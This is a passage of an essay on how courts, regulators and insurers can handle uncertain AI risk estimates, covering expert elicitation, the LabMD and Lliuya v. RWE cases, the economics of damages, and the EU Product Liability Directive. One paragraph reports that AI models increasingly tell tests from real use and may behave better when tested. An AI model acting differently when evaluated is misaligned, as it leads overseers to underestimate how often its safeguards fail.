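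#### How far the experts disagreed

The nine human experts differed much more over quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than over probabilities. For quantities, the disagreement also grew as the imagined AI became more capable. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while an estimate of damage has no upper limit. One expert, apparently overlooking the figure for a world without AI, gave an estimate only a third as large. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

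The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied, so the human experts' estimate of how much AI increases the total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated one. The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable system, which makes little sense when that system can do everything the weaker one can.

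Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were far from the group's average, as they would have reason to do. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38, so for some experts the two were barely related. This tests consistency, not accuracy, and the researchers acknowledge that all nine experts could be far from the truth.

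They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. Their better argument for publishing them is that numbers show experts exactly what to discuss. Two experts may both call a risk "high" without realising that one would put the same step at 5% and the other at 50%.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) has a much broader scope. It criticises current assessments for testing selected dangers and leaving assumptions undocumented, and offers a workbook that leads an assessor through the ways an AI system could harm society. The workbook combines the answers into a report card with an estimate for each risk. This wider search makes the assessor less likely to miss a danger. But estimates of a system's total risk are harder to base on data than estimates of the change AI makes to a crime that police and insurers already record.

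#### The evidence behind the estimates

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that these ranges are unlikely to narrow soon. Bengio and colleagues find that criminals' use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but systematic data on how often it happens and how much damage it does remain limited. Evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks is growing, though much of it comes from AI companies' own analyses.

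Testing before release has also become less reliable, because models more often distinguish a test from real use. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, an assessor who relies on the results will underestimate the chance that safeguards fail, and any overall risk estimate that uses that figure will also be too low.

Some companies have acted on a risk without estimating its probability. In 2025, several released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They could decide that the safeguards were worth having without knowing whether the chance of this was 0.01% or 1%.

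### How likely is "likely"? The LabMD case

The Federal Trade Commission's test for an unfair practice covers a significant risk of concrete harm as well as small harm to many people. In its 1980 policy statement, the FTC cited a case against a company that had given away sample razor blades in a way that could let small children get hold of them. The LabMD case raised the question of how small a risk could count.

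Someone at LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory, had installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on the billing manager's computer, against company policy. From July 2007 to May 2008, a file with the names, Social Security numbers and other details of 9,300 people was open to a network with two to five million users at any time. A data-security company downloaded the file, tried to sell LabMD its services, and later arranged for the Federal Trade Commission to receive it. The agency identified nobody who had suffered identity theft as a result.

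An administrative judge dismissed the FTC's complaint against LabMD because the agency had not proved that substantial injury had happened or was likely. The FTC's commissioners reversed this decision in *In the Matter of LabMD, Inc* (Ramirez, 2016). They held that disclosing medical information was a harm in itself and that exposing the file was likely to cause substantial injury. On the second point, they considered the probability of an injury together with its size. According to a passage quoted in Inside Privacy's *FTC: LabMD's Data Security Practices Violated the FTC Act*, a serious enough injury can make a practice unfair even if the injury is unlikely, and the assessment "does not require precise quantification". This is close to judging a practice by its expected harm without having to calculate it.

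The commissioners relied on an earlier case about International Harvester tractors that could spray hot fuel on their drivers. The agency had found the company's failure to warn farmers unfair even though the risk was below 0.001%, according to WilmerHale's *LabMD Opinion Reverses ALJ Decision*.

That is about the same as the extra risk to each user in case B, one in 100,000. But with a million users, the chance that the system in case B injures at least one of them is above 99.99%, so it is fair to call injury likely. In case C the disaster is improbable, however many people it would affect. The tractor case therefore supports action in case B much more strongly than in case C.

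LabMD appealed, and the federal appeals court suspended the order later in 2016 while it considered the case. WilmerHale's *Eleventh Circuit Grants Stay of FTC Order Against LabMD* reports that the judges said "likely" could not include "something that has a low likelihood". IAPP's *US appeals court narrows FTC's unfair standard in LabMD case* reports that they did not require a high probability either. On this reading, the FTC could not use its unfairness power in case C.

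The final ruling, *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2018), left the question open. Judge Gerald Tjoflat assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's poor security was unfair, but cancelled the order as unenforceable because it told the company to run a reasonable security programme without naming any particular practice to stop. He suggested that an order to prevent employees from installing unauthorised programs might have stood. A regulator in case C would have a similar difficulty even with a perfect estimate of the risk, and would do better to require the redesign than to order a reasonably safe system.

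### One per cent in thirty years: *Lliuya v. RWE*

A German court put a number on the risk of a future flood, and the claimant lost because of it. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide in the Peruvian Andes, feared that a lake swollen by melting glaciers would flood his home, so he sued the German energy company RWE for part of the cost of protecting it. According to Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims*, he wanted RWE to pay a share equal to its share of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, which the parties put at 0.47% when he sued and 0.38% by the time of the decision.

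In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm accepted that German civil law can make major emitters liable for climate risks to someone's property, but it dismissed Saul Luciano Lliuya's claim against RWE. The court's experts put the chance of a lake flood reaching his house within 30 years at 1%. Baker McKenzie's *Germany milestone decision gives a tailwind to climate lawsuits against companies* (2025) reports that they expected water no more than 20 centimetres deep, which would not damage the structure. Lliuya's expert argued that thawing permafrost was weakening the rock above the lake, and that this raised the chance to 10% or even 20%. EAPIL's *The Regional Court of Hamm Rules on Saul Luciano Lliuya v. RWE* (2025) reports that the judges rejected his objections to the method and approved of an analysis based on conditions at the site.

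*Groundbreaking climate ruling against RWE* (2025), from the campaign group Germanwatch, treats the decision as a legal breakthrough, while RWE's *Hamm Higher Regional Court rejects Peruvian plaintiff's appeal as unfounded* (2025) describes a failed attempt to set a precedent. The court's view on liability was important but did not decide the outcome, so another court could more easily depart from it.

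The court considered a 1% chance over 30 years, or about 0.03% a year, too low. The disaster in case C, at 0.1% a year, has a 3% chance over 30 years, which is three times as high, though still far below what Lliuya's expert had argued for. But the judges also considered the trivial damage the water would do, so their decision does not establish that a 3% chance of losing $5 billion would be too small. The decision does show that judges are willing to choose between estimates that differ by a factor of ten or more when they have appointed the experts themselves.

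In the case against Meta, the New Mexico First Judicial District Court applied a stricter rule without calculating a probability. Judge Biedscheid limited relief to harms already under way and "highly probable risks of harm", which is partly why he cut the state's 15-year plan to five years. He followed earlier New Mexico decisions that allow a judge to stop an activity that will very probably cause a public nuisance. If the danger is merely uncertain, the judge may leave the victims to claim damages after the harm occurs. Case C would fail this test, and leaving its victims to claim damages would also be a poor solution because the company could never pay them.

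### Whether a figure that nobody can check should move money

Critics of these estimates can point to the last column of the table for case C. Ten years without a disaster is the most likely result whether the yearly chance is 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%. A regulator who began by thinking the three equally plausible would still give the 1% figure a 31% chance of being right afterwards. A company that has to pay based on the highest estimate could not disprove it within any period that matters to the business, and a state that had accepted the lowest estimate could not disprove that one either.

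People with an interest in the answer may also estimate badly. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at about 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, so the engineers were roughly right, but that record took 30 years to collect. An AI developer's managers have similar reasons to prefer a low number, and a claimant's experts have reasons to prefer a high one.

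Defenders reply that refusing to use a number means treating the risk as zero, an estimate that nobody on the panel gave. They also argue that many decisions need only a range. The redesign in case C is worth requiring at any yearly chance of disaster above 0.04%, so a regulator does not have to decide between 0.1% and 1%. An event tree can help even when nobody agrees on the total, because halving the chance that safeguards fail halves the risk of disaster, whatever the other three numbers are.

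An insurer can also work with a range. It might charge $10 million for the first year, require the company to report near misses, and adjust the price as it learns more. If the price is too high, a competitor can undercut it. These corrections are slow when disasters are extremely rare, and hardly any insurers compete to cover losses of $5 billion. But both sides agree to the price in advance, and a mistake affects only one year's premium.

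A court that orders a payment has no such opportunity to revise it. Weil's punitive damages, for example, would rise in proportion to the estimate, and the company would have to pay them after a single trial. The critics' objection is strong against such payments, but much weaker against a duty to take a precaution that makes sense across most of the range of estimates. If the company ignores the duty, the regulator can impose a civil penalty without estimating the risk again, though the statutory cap must be high enough for the penalty to matter to the company.

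### Records that would make the estimates checkable

Nobody can directly check an estimate that a disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening, but it is possible to test the experts who made it. Some analysts do this by also asking the experts questions whose answers the analysts already know. If an expert gives ranges for 20 such questions and is 90% sure of each range, about 18 should contain the true value. An expert whose ranges contain it only ten times is overconfident, and the analysts can give that expert's other answers less weight.

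Experts could also forecast smaller events that happen often enough to count, such as how many attempts to get round a system's safeguards will succeed in the next three months. If an expert gives a 10% chance to each of 100 events, about ten should happen. Comparing these forecasts with what happens would test the numbers that go into the tree, though a good record on them would not guarantee accuracy on a 1-in-1,000 disaster.

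Incident data would have to include failed attempts as well as successful ones. Murray and colleagues found that attackers reveal little about attempts that fail, and that victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Different sources gave widely different values for the same statistic. Developers could fill part of the gap by recording how often people seriously try to misuse their systems, how often safeguards stop them, and what happens when the safeguards fail. The laws in California and New York that require reports of serious incidents will help, but a risk model also requires data on near misses.

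Developers may be reluctant to keep records of near misses if claimants can use them in court. Confidential reporting, which American aviation has used since 1976, is a partial solution. NASA collects reports of near misses from pilots and others, and the aviation regulator generally does not use them to punish the people who file them. A similar body for AI could publish totals without naming companies.

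Researchers can already begin to test the cyber models. Murray and colleagues estimated how much losses would rise once attackers had AI that could solve the hardest problems they had chosen from the two hacking tests, and AI models have improved greatly since October 2025. Researchers could use insurers' and police records of ransomware attacks on small companies to check whether the human experts' estimates or the much lower simulated ones were closer to actual losses. They would have to allow for better defences and the safeguards that prevent many attackers from using the strongest models freely.

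## Who should bear the uncertainty, and how much do errors matter?

Courts will often be wrong when they estimate losses like these. How much an error matters depends partly on whether the company could have predicted it. Kaplow and Shavell (1996), in *Accuracy in the Assessment of Damages*, argue that more accurate awards cannot change a company's behaviour if the company did not know, when it chose its precautions, how much harm it might cause.

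Errors in individual awards need not distort a company's incentives if they are unpredictable and average out. Suppose a court can identify the ten people the system injures in case B, each of whom has lost $500,000. The court's methods are crude, so it awards $300,000 to five of them and $700,000 to the other five, and nobody can predict who will get which. Every award is wrong by $200,000, but the total is $5 million, which is the harm the company did. A safety measure that prevents one injury saves the company $500,000 on average, so the company will pay $450,000 for it but not $550,000, just as it would if the court made no mistakes.

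The victims fare less well, because five of them bear $200,000 of their own loss while the others get a windfall. Random errors are therefore a serious problem if the goal is to compensate each person correctly, but a minor one if the goal is mainly to deter harm.

### When a more accurate award is worth its cost

Careless drivers know roughly how much harm a crash does on average, but not whom they will hit. Kaplow, in *Information and the aim of adjudication*, uses this example to argue that a court gains nothing in deterrence by working out each victim's exact loss. It could award the average loss and save the cost of the extra work.

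Awarding average damages distorts a company's precautions if the company can foresee differences in harm. Suppose an injury costs an adult $300,000 and a child $700,000, but the court awards $500,000 to both. A developer that knows its users' ages will spend too little on protecting children and too much on protecting adults. It will refuse to spend $600,000 to prevent an injury to a child, but will spend $400,000 to prevent an injury to an adult. The court should therefore distinguish children from adults. For deterrence, it need not estimate each child's future earnings, which the developer could not have known.

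A company can sometimes pay to learn how dangerous its product is. Suppose an AI system will do either $2 million or $10 million of harm, with equal probability. A $500,000 study would show which, and a $4 million redesign would prevent all the harm. If courts award damages equal to the actual harm, a developer that skips the study expects to pay $6 million unless it redesigns the system, so it buys the redesign. With the study, it redesigns only the more dangerous system, and its average cost is $3.5 million, including the study. But if courts always award the $6 million average, the developer has no reason to do the study, because it would redesign the system whatever the result. Accurate awards can therefore encourage research as well as precautions.

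They can also encourage wasteful litigation. An expert who charges $200,000 and moves the award by $1 million is a good investment for the side that hires her, even if the other side's expert moves it back. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), a survey of the economics of accident law, cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar victims receive.

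### Errors that distort the incentive

Averaging does not remove errors that are all in the same direction, such as the overcount of Black borrowers in the Ally case. A court also cannot assume that the truth lies halfway between opposing experts. In New Mexico, the midpoint between the two sides' estimates of repair costs was about $1.9 billion, which would be right only if both sides were wrong by the same amount.

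Unpredictable awards also deter a company less than predictable ones when it can't pay the highest award. Suppose the harm is $5 million and the court awards either $3 million or $7 million, with equal probability. A company with only $5 million would pay either $3 million or $5 million, an average of $4 million. It would pay $5 million if the court always awarded $5 million.

Kaplow and Shavell (1992), in *Accuracy in the Determination of Liability*, consider mistakes about whether a defendant is liable at all. If a careless company always pays $5 million and a careful one never pays, being careful saves $5 million. But if courts wrongly clear 20% of careless companies and wrongly hold 30% of careful ones liable, a careless company expects to pay $4 million and a careful one $1.5 million, so being careful saves only $2.5 million. Rules that make it easier for plaintiffs to win against careful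 and careless companies alike can therefore weaken the incentive to be careful.

Some companies also dislike risk, and may withdraw a useful product because of a small chance of a ruinous award. Shavell shows that the best award is somewhat less than the harm if such a company has no insurance, but equal to the harm if it can buy insurance at a fair price. Many insurers still exclude AI risks or leave their cover unclear, so risk-averse companies without insurance may be common among smaller developers.

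The risk to the company also depends on whether the harms happen together. Suppose each of a million users has a 1% chance of losing $100, so the expected total is $1 million. If the losses are independent, the company's bill will be within about $20,000 of that figure 95% of the time. If a single flaw would affect everyone at once, each user's risk is the same, but the company has a 99% chance of owing nothing and a 1% chance of owing $100 million.

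Franzoni (2015), in *Liability law and uncertainty spreading*, concludes that strict liability works better for independent harms, provided victims dislike uncertainty at least as much as the company does. When harms are correlated and there are many victims, negligence works better, because a careful company pays nothing and each victim absorbs a small part of the loss. Harms from flaws in AI models are often correlated, since every customer uses the same software. This argument for negligence is good when each person loses $100 but poor when each injury costs $500,000, because Franzoni's formulas are approximations for small losses and a badly injured person cannot easily absorb the cost.

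#### Settling out of fear

A company may also settle a weak claim because it cannot risk losing. In 1995 a US appeals court refused to let haemophiliacs who had caught HIV from blood products sue the manufacturers as a class. The manufacturers had won 12 of the 13 cases tried by then, but Judge Posner warned that a single class trial could cost them $25 billion and bankrupt them. If the victims won one case in 13, separate trials of all their claims would cost the manufacturers about $1.9 billion, with little uncertainty. A single trial would have the same average cost, but the manufacturers would pay either nothing or $25 billion. Many managers would settle for far more than $1.9 billion to avoid that risk.

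Claimants can also settle because they fear losing. Walter Merricks settled with Mastercard for less than 2% of what he had claimed. A very uncertain award can therefore raise or lower a settlement, depending on which side a loss would hurt more. If a court tried a few representative cases first, both sides would see what a typical claim is worth.

### The EU's new product liability rules

Under the ordinary burden of proof, victims bear the uncertainty because they lose if nobody can tell what caused the harm. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) moves some of that uncertainty to manufacturers. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and keeps the 1985 directive's rule that manufacturers are strictly liable for damage caused by defects. It replaces that directive for products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026.

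A claimant who shows that a claim is plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and that one caused the other, but several presumptions help them do so.

| What the court finds | What it then presumes |
|---|---|
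| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective and the damage is typical of the defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both |

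The company may rebut any of these. It also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product. This defence matters a great deal for AI because it leaves victims bearing the risk of undiscoverable defects. Member states may remove it, and Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it.

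When two companies are liable for the same damage, a victim can claim the whole amount from either. The companies then have to work out how much each of them owes.

#### Which losses the directive covers

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. Only individuals can claim. A teenager could claim for diagnosed depression but not for being upset.

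The overcharged customers in case A cannot claim compensation under the directive, because they have lost only money. The same applies if an AI agent makes a bad investment, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out. The directive does not cover discrimination or loss of privacy either, though victims may have claims under other laws. In case C, the directive gives nobody a claim until the disaster happens.

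#### When a presumption makes a company pay too much

The thirty injured users in case B could benefit most, if a court has already found the system defective. Their injuries are all typical of the defect, so the court would presume that the system caused them all. The company could reply with statistics showing a two-in-three chance that each injury had another cause.

If the court accepts this as a rebuttal, the company pays nothing. If the court demands evidence about each individual, which the company can't provide any more than the users could, the company pays $15 million for $5 million of harm. The directive doesn't specify which kind of evidence is enough, and it doesn't provide for proportional payment, which would produce the right total.

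The overpayment can be much larger. If the system increased the number of injuries only from 20 to 21, a company that did not rebut the presumption would pay $10.5 million for $500,000 of harm.

Litigation may lead companies to withdraw products that do more good than harm. Merrell Dow stopped selling Bendectin, the morning sickness drug in the *Daubert* case, in 1983 because of the cost of litigation, although regulators had not found that it caused birth defects. American regulators approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013. In the meantime, many pregnant women went without an effective treatment, and that loss was not included in any damages award.

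#### How many countries are ready

All 27 member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*), bringing the number that have finished to at least four.

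Other states will miss the deadline. Januschewsky reports that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. Sweden's proposed law would take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). If a state misses the deadline, a victim generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company, but judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can.

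The laws may also differ between countries. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", which could make the last presumption in the table easier to obtain. No court has yet applied the new rules, so nobody knows how often the presumptions will decide a case.

### The cartel presumption and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

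Under a 2014 directive, courts in the EU already presume that a cartel caused harm unless its members prove otherwise. Claimants still have to prove how much they lost, but judges may estimate the amount if a precise calculation is practically impossible or excessively difficult. European tenants who proved that landlords had fixed rents through shared software would probably benefit from these rules, provided the arrangement counted as a cartel.

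The case for this presumption rests on evidence about past cartels. A 2009 study for the European Commission, led by the consultancy Oxera, found that 93% of the cartels it examined had raised prices. A presumption that is wrong about 7% of the time is easy to defend, but in case B, a presumption of causation would be wrong for two claimants in three. Legislators who want similar rules for AI should first find out how often a particular kind of defect causes a particular kind of harm.

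A presumption about the amount of harm needs the same care. Hungarian law presumes that a cartel raised prices by 10% unless someone proves otherwise, but the average increase in the Oxera study was about 20%. If nobody challenges the 10%, awards will be too low on average.

The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on a company's fault. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* describes it as common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof. Narayanan and Potkewitz (2024), in *A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms*, explain that developers of high-risk systems would have had to disclose records to claimants, and courts would sometimes have presumed a causal link. A job applicant rejected by biased software might have benefited, because national fault rules cover some losses that the product directive excludes.

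The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which the manufacturer has to pay. The product directive already covers AI that injures people the way a faulty charger does, so financial loss and discrimination are stronger reasons for another law.

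Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. The Act can deter companies with fines, but it doesn't compensate victims.

Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes growing concern about who is responsible when an AI agent causes harm during testing. The product directive lets a manufacturer defend itself by proving that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, so a developer whose unreleased system did damage during a test might avoid liability under the directive. However, van Sparrentak's proposed law would cover testing.

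### Why a developer may prefer not to know

Developers hold most of the evidence that would reduce the uncertainty, including logs, user numbers and internal experiments. A disclosure duty helps claimants obtain evidence that already exists, but it may strengthen developers' incentive not to investigate, which Ramakrishnan described.

The earlier example of a $500,000 study shows why. Suppose victims have a 20% chance of winning without the study and a 90% chance if they can use it in court. A developer that skips the study expects to pay only 20% of $6 million, or $1.2 million, so it doesn't redesign the system. If it does the study, it redesigns the more dangerous system and pays most of the damages for the less dangerous one.

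| What the developer does | Its expected cost | Cost to everyone, including victims |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the study | $1.2 million | $6 million |
| Does the study | $3.4 million | $3.5 million |
| Skips the study, but courts then presume harm | $4 million | $4 million |

The last row assumes that victims would have a 90% chance of winning against a developer that had not studied its product. A developer that skipped the study would then redesign the system, so doing the study would save it money. A presumption aimed at companies that fail to investigate can therefore reverse the incentive to skip the study. The product directive doesn't quite do this, because its penalty for non-disclosure applies to evidence the company has. A company that never ran the experiment has nothing to withhold, though a claimant might still argue that proof is excessively difficult.

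Court filings unsealed in November 2025 in litigation against Meta described an internal 2020 study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs said Meta had buried the finding, while Meta said the study's method was flawed. Another company's lawyers could easily conclude that not running such a study is safer. It is hard to measure how often this happens, because there is little record of studies that companies never begin.

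Courts could protect internal research by refusing to admit it as evidence, much as American courts generally do not accept a later repair as proof that a company was negligent. This would encourage research but take away some claimants' best evidence. Making basic safety research compulsory would be better, because a company could no longer gain by avoiding it.

### Whether compulsory records work

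The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically and companies to keep the logs for at least six months, though legislators have postponed these duties until at least December 2027. Six months is much too short for damages claims. The Product Liability Directive gives victims three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and it usually allows claims for up to ten years after the product's release.

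Keeping logs for longer creates a privacy risk, but companies can limit it by removing names and keeping only a sample. In 2025, a judge in the *New York Times*' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Such a sample could show how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice, but a court would need a particular victim's own record to find out what the chatbot told them.

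Audits work only if companies have to commission them and auditors have reason to be honest. New York City has required bias audits of some hiring software since 2023. Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. The law lets employers decide whether their software is covered, so many of the others may have been complying, but outsiders could not tell.

An experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, India, was more encouraging. The factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked part of their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited polluted less. An AI audit is harder to check than a chimney reading, but the same rules on who chooses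 and pays the auditor could apply.

Incident reports help regulators find new problems but are a poor basis for calculating damages. In medicine, where reporting systems are decades old, Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, find that mandatory AI reporting covers little of the industry. The EU rules apply to high-risk systems and the most powerful general models, and the authorities that receive the reports have no duty to combine or publish them. The California and New York laws cover even less and do not require companies to publish their reports.

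Mengesha and colleagues also show how much public counts depend on what companies choose to reveal. They searched an incident database for conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. They counted two in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Only six of the twelve matching entries for 2025 described individual cases. Most of the total presumably came from broader reports, one of which was based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The jump is therefore weak evidence about whether chatbots had become more dangerous.

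Incident counts alone do not give a rate of harm. If incidents triple while use quadruples, the rate has fallen by a quarter. Mengesha and colleagues find that data on use are missing or private for most kinds of AI harm, and recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range is too wide. Requiring companies to report user numbers and hours of use would be an inexpensive improvement, and would reveal much less about individuals than their conversations do.

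Outside researchers with access to a company's data could provide better evidence than any of these records, because they can test causes as well as count incidents. But they depend on the company to supply complete data. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a dataset it had given to researchers studying politics and misinformation left out about half of its American users. The missing users were people whose political leanings Facebook could not detect, and their omission undermined years of work. An independent auditor with access to the original records could have checked the data before the researchers began.
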